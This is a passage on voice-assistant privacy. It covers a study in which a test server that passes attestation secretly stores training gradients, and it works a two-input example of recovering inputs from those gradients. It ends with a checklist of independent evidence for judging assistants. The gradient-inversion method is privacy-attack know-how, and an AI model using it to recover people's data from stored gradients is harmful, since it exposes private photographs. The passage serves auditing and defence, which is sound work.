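Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, point out that even if the code and the program matched perfectly, attestation would show only which program a server is running, not whether that program keeps or learns from the data. They built two small test servers to demonstrate this. Both ran approved programs, passed the same checks and returned identical versions of 27 photographs, but one also secretly stored the gradients from a single training step.

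Those slopes can reveal the photograph itself. In the earlier example of a unit with two inputs, the slopes were −0.7 and −2.8 for the weights and −1.4 for the constant. Dividing each weight's slope by the constant's slope gives 0.5 and 2, the unit's inputs. This works because each weight affects the error in proportion to its input, while the constant acts like a weight whose input is always 1.

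Husain and Nguyen recovered each photograph this way, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, from about 48 KB of stored data. A server could therefore delete a photograph and still hold a small copy of it as training data.

The test used a network that makes this recovery easy, and it did not involve Apple's servers, so it provides no evidence that Apple keeps anything. Researchers can inspect the approved programs in Apple's system, and a careful reviewer might find the code that stores the slopes. But the phone can't find that code itself. It checks that Apple has approved and published the program, so users still depend on someone having studied the program closely. Husain and Nguyen recommend that independent reviewers check what each program can store and send out, which would be more useful than another general promise of privacy.

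### A checklist for judging an assistant

A maker's statement is a reasonable place to start, but each of these questions calls for evidence that someone else could obtain or check.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does every new user learn that it is an AI? | A test with guests who did not see the set-up screens |
| How often does it wake by mistake? | At least 2,000 hours of speech without the wake phrase, with a record of each activation and upload |
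| Whom does it misunderstand? | Wrong actions and early cut-offs for each group of speakers, with results for individuals |
| Do users catch its mistakes before it acts? | Read-backs with some wrong names, and a count of how many people object |
| What leaves the device? | A traffic recording made during known requests, compared with the device's own privacy report |
| What does the company keep? | A data request for a test account, compared with a diary of everything said to it |
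| Do requests affect advertising? | Several accounts per topic, assigned at random, with control accounts that make neutral requests |
| Can outsiders check the servers? | The exact software in use, source code that compiles to the same program, and tests of live servers |
| Do users understand their settings? | Their answers about who may hear them, compared with the settings on their accounts |
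| Do the results still hold after an update? | The same tests again, with a record of the model files as well as the system version |
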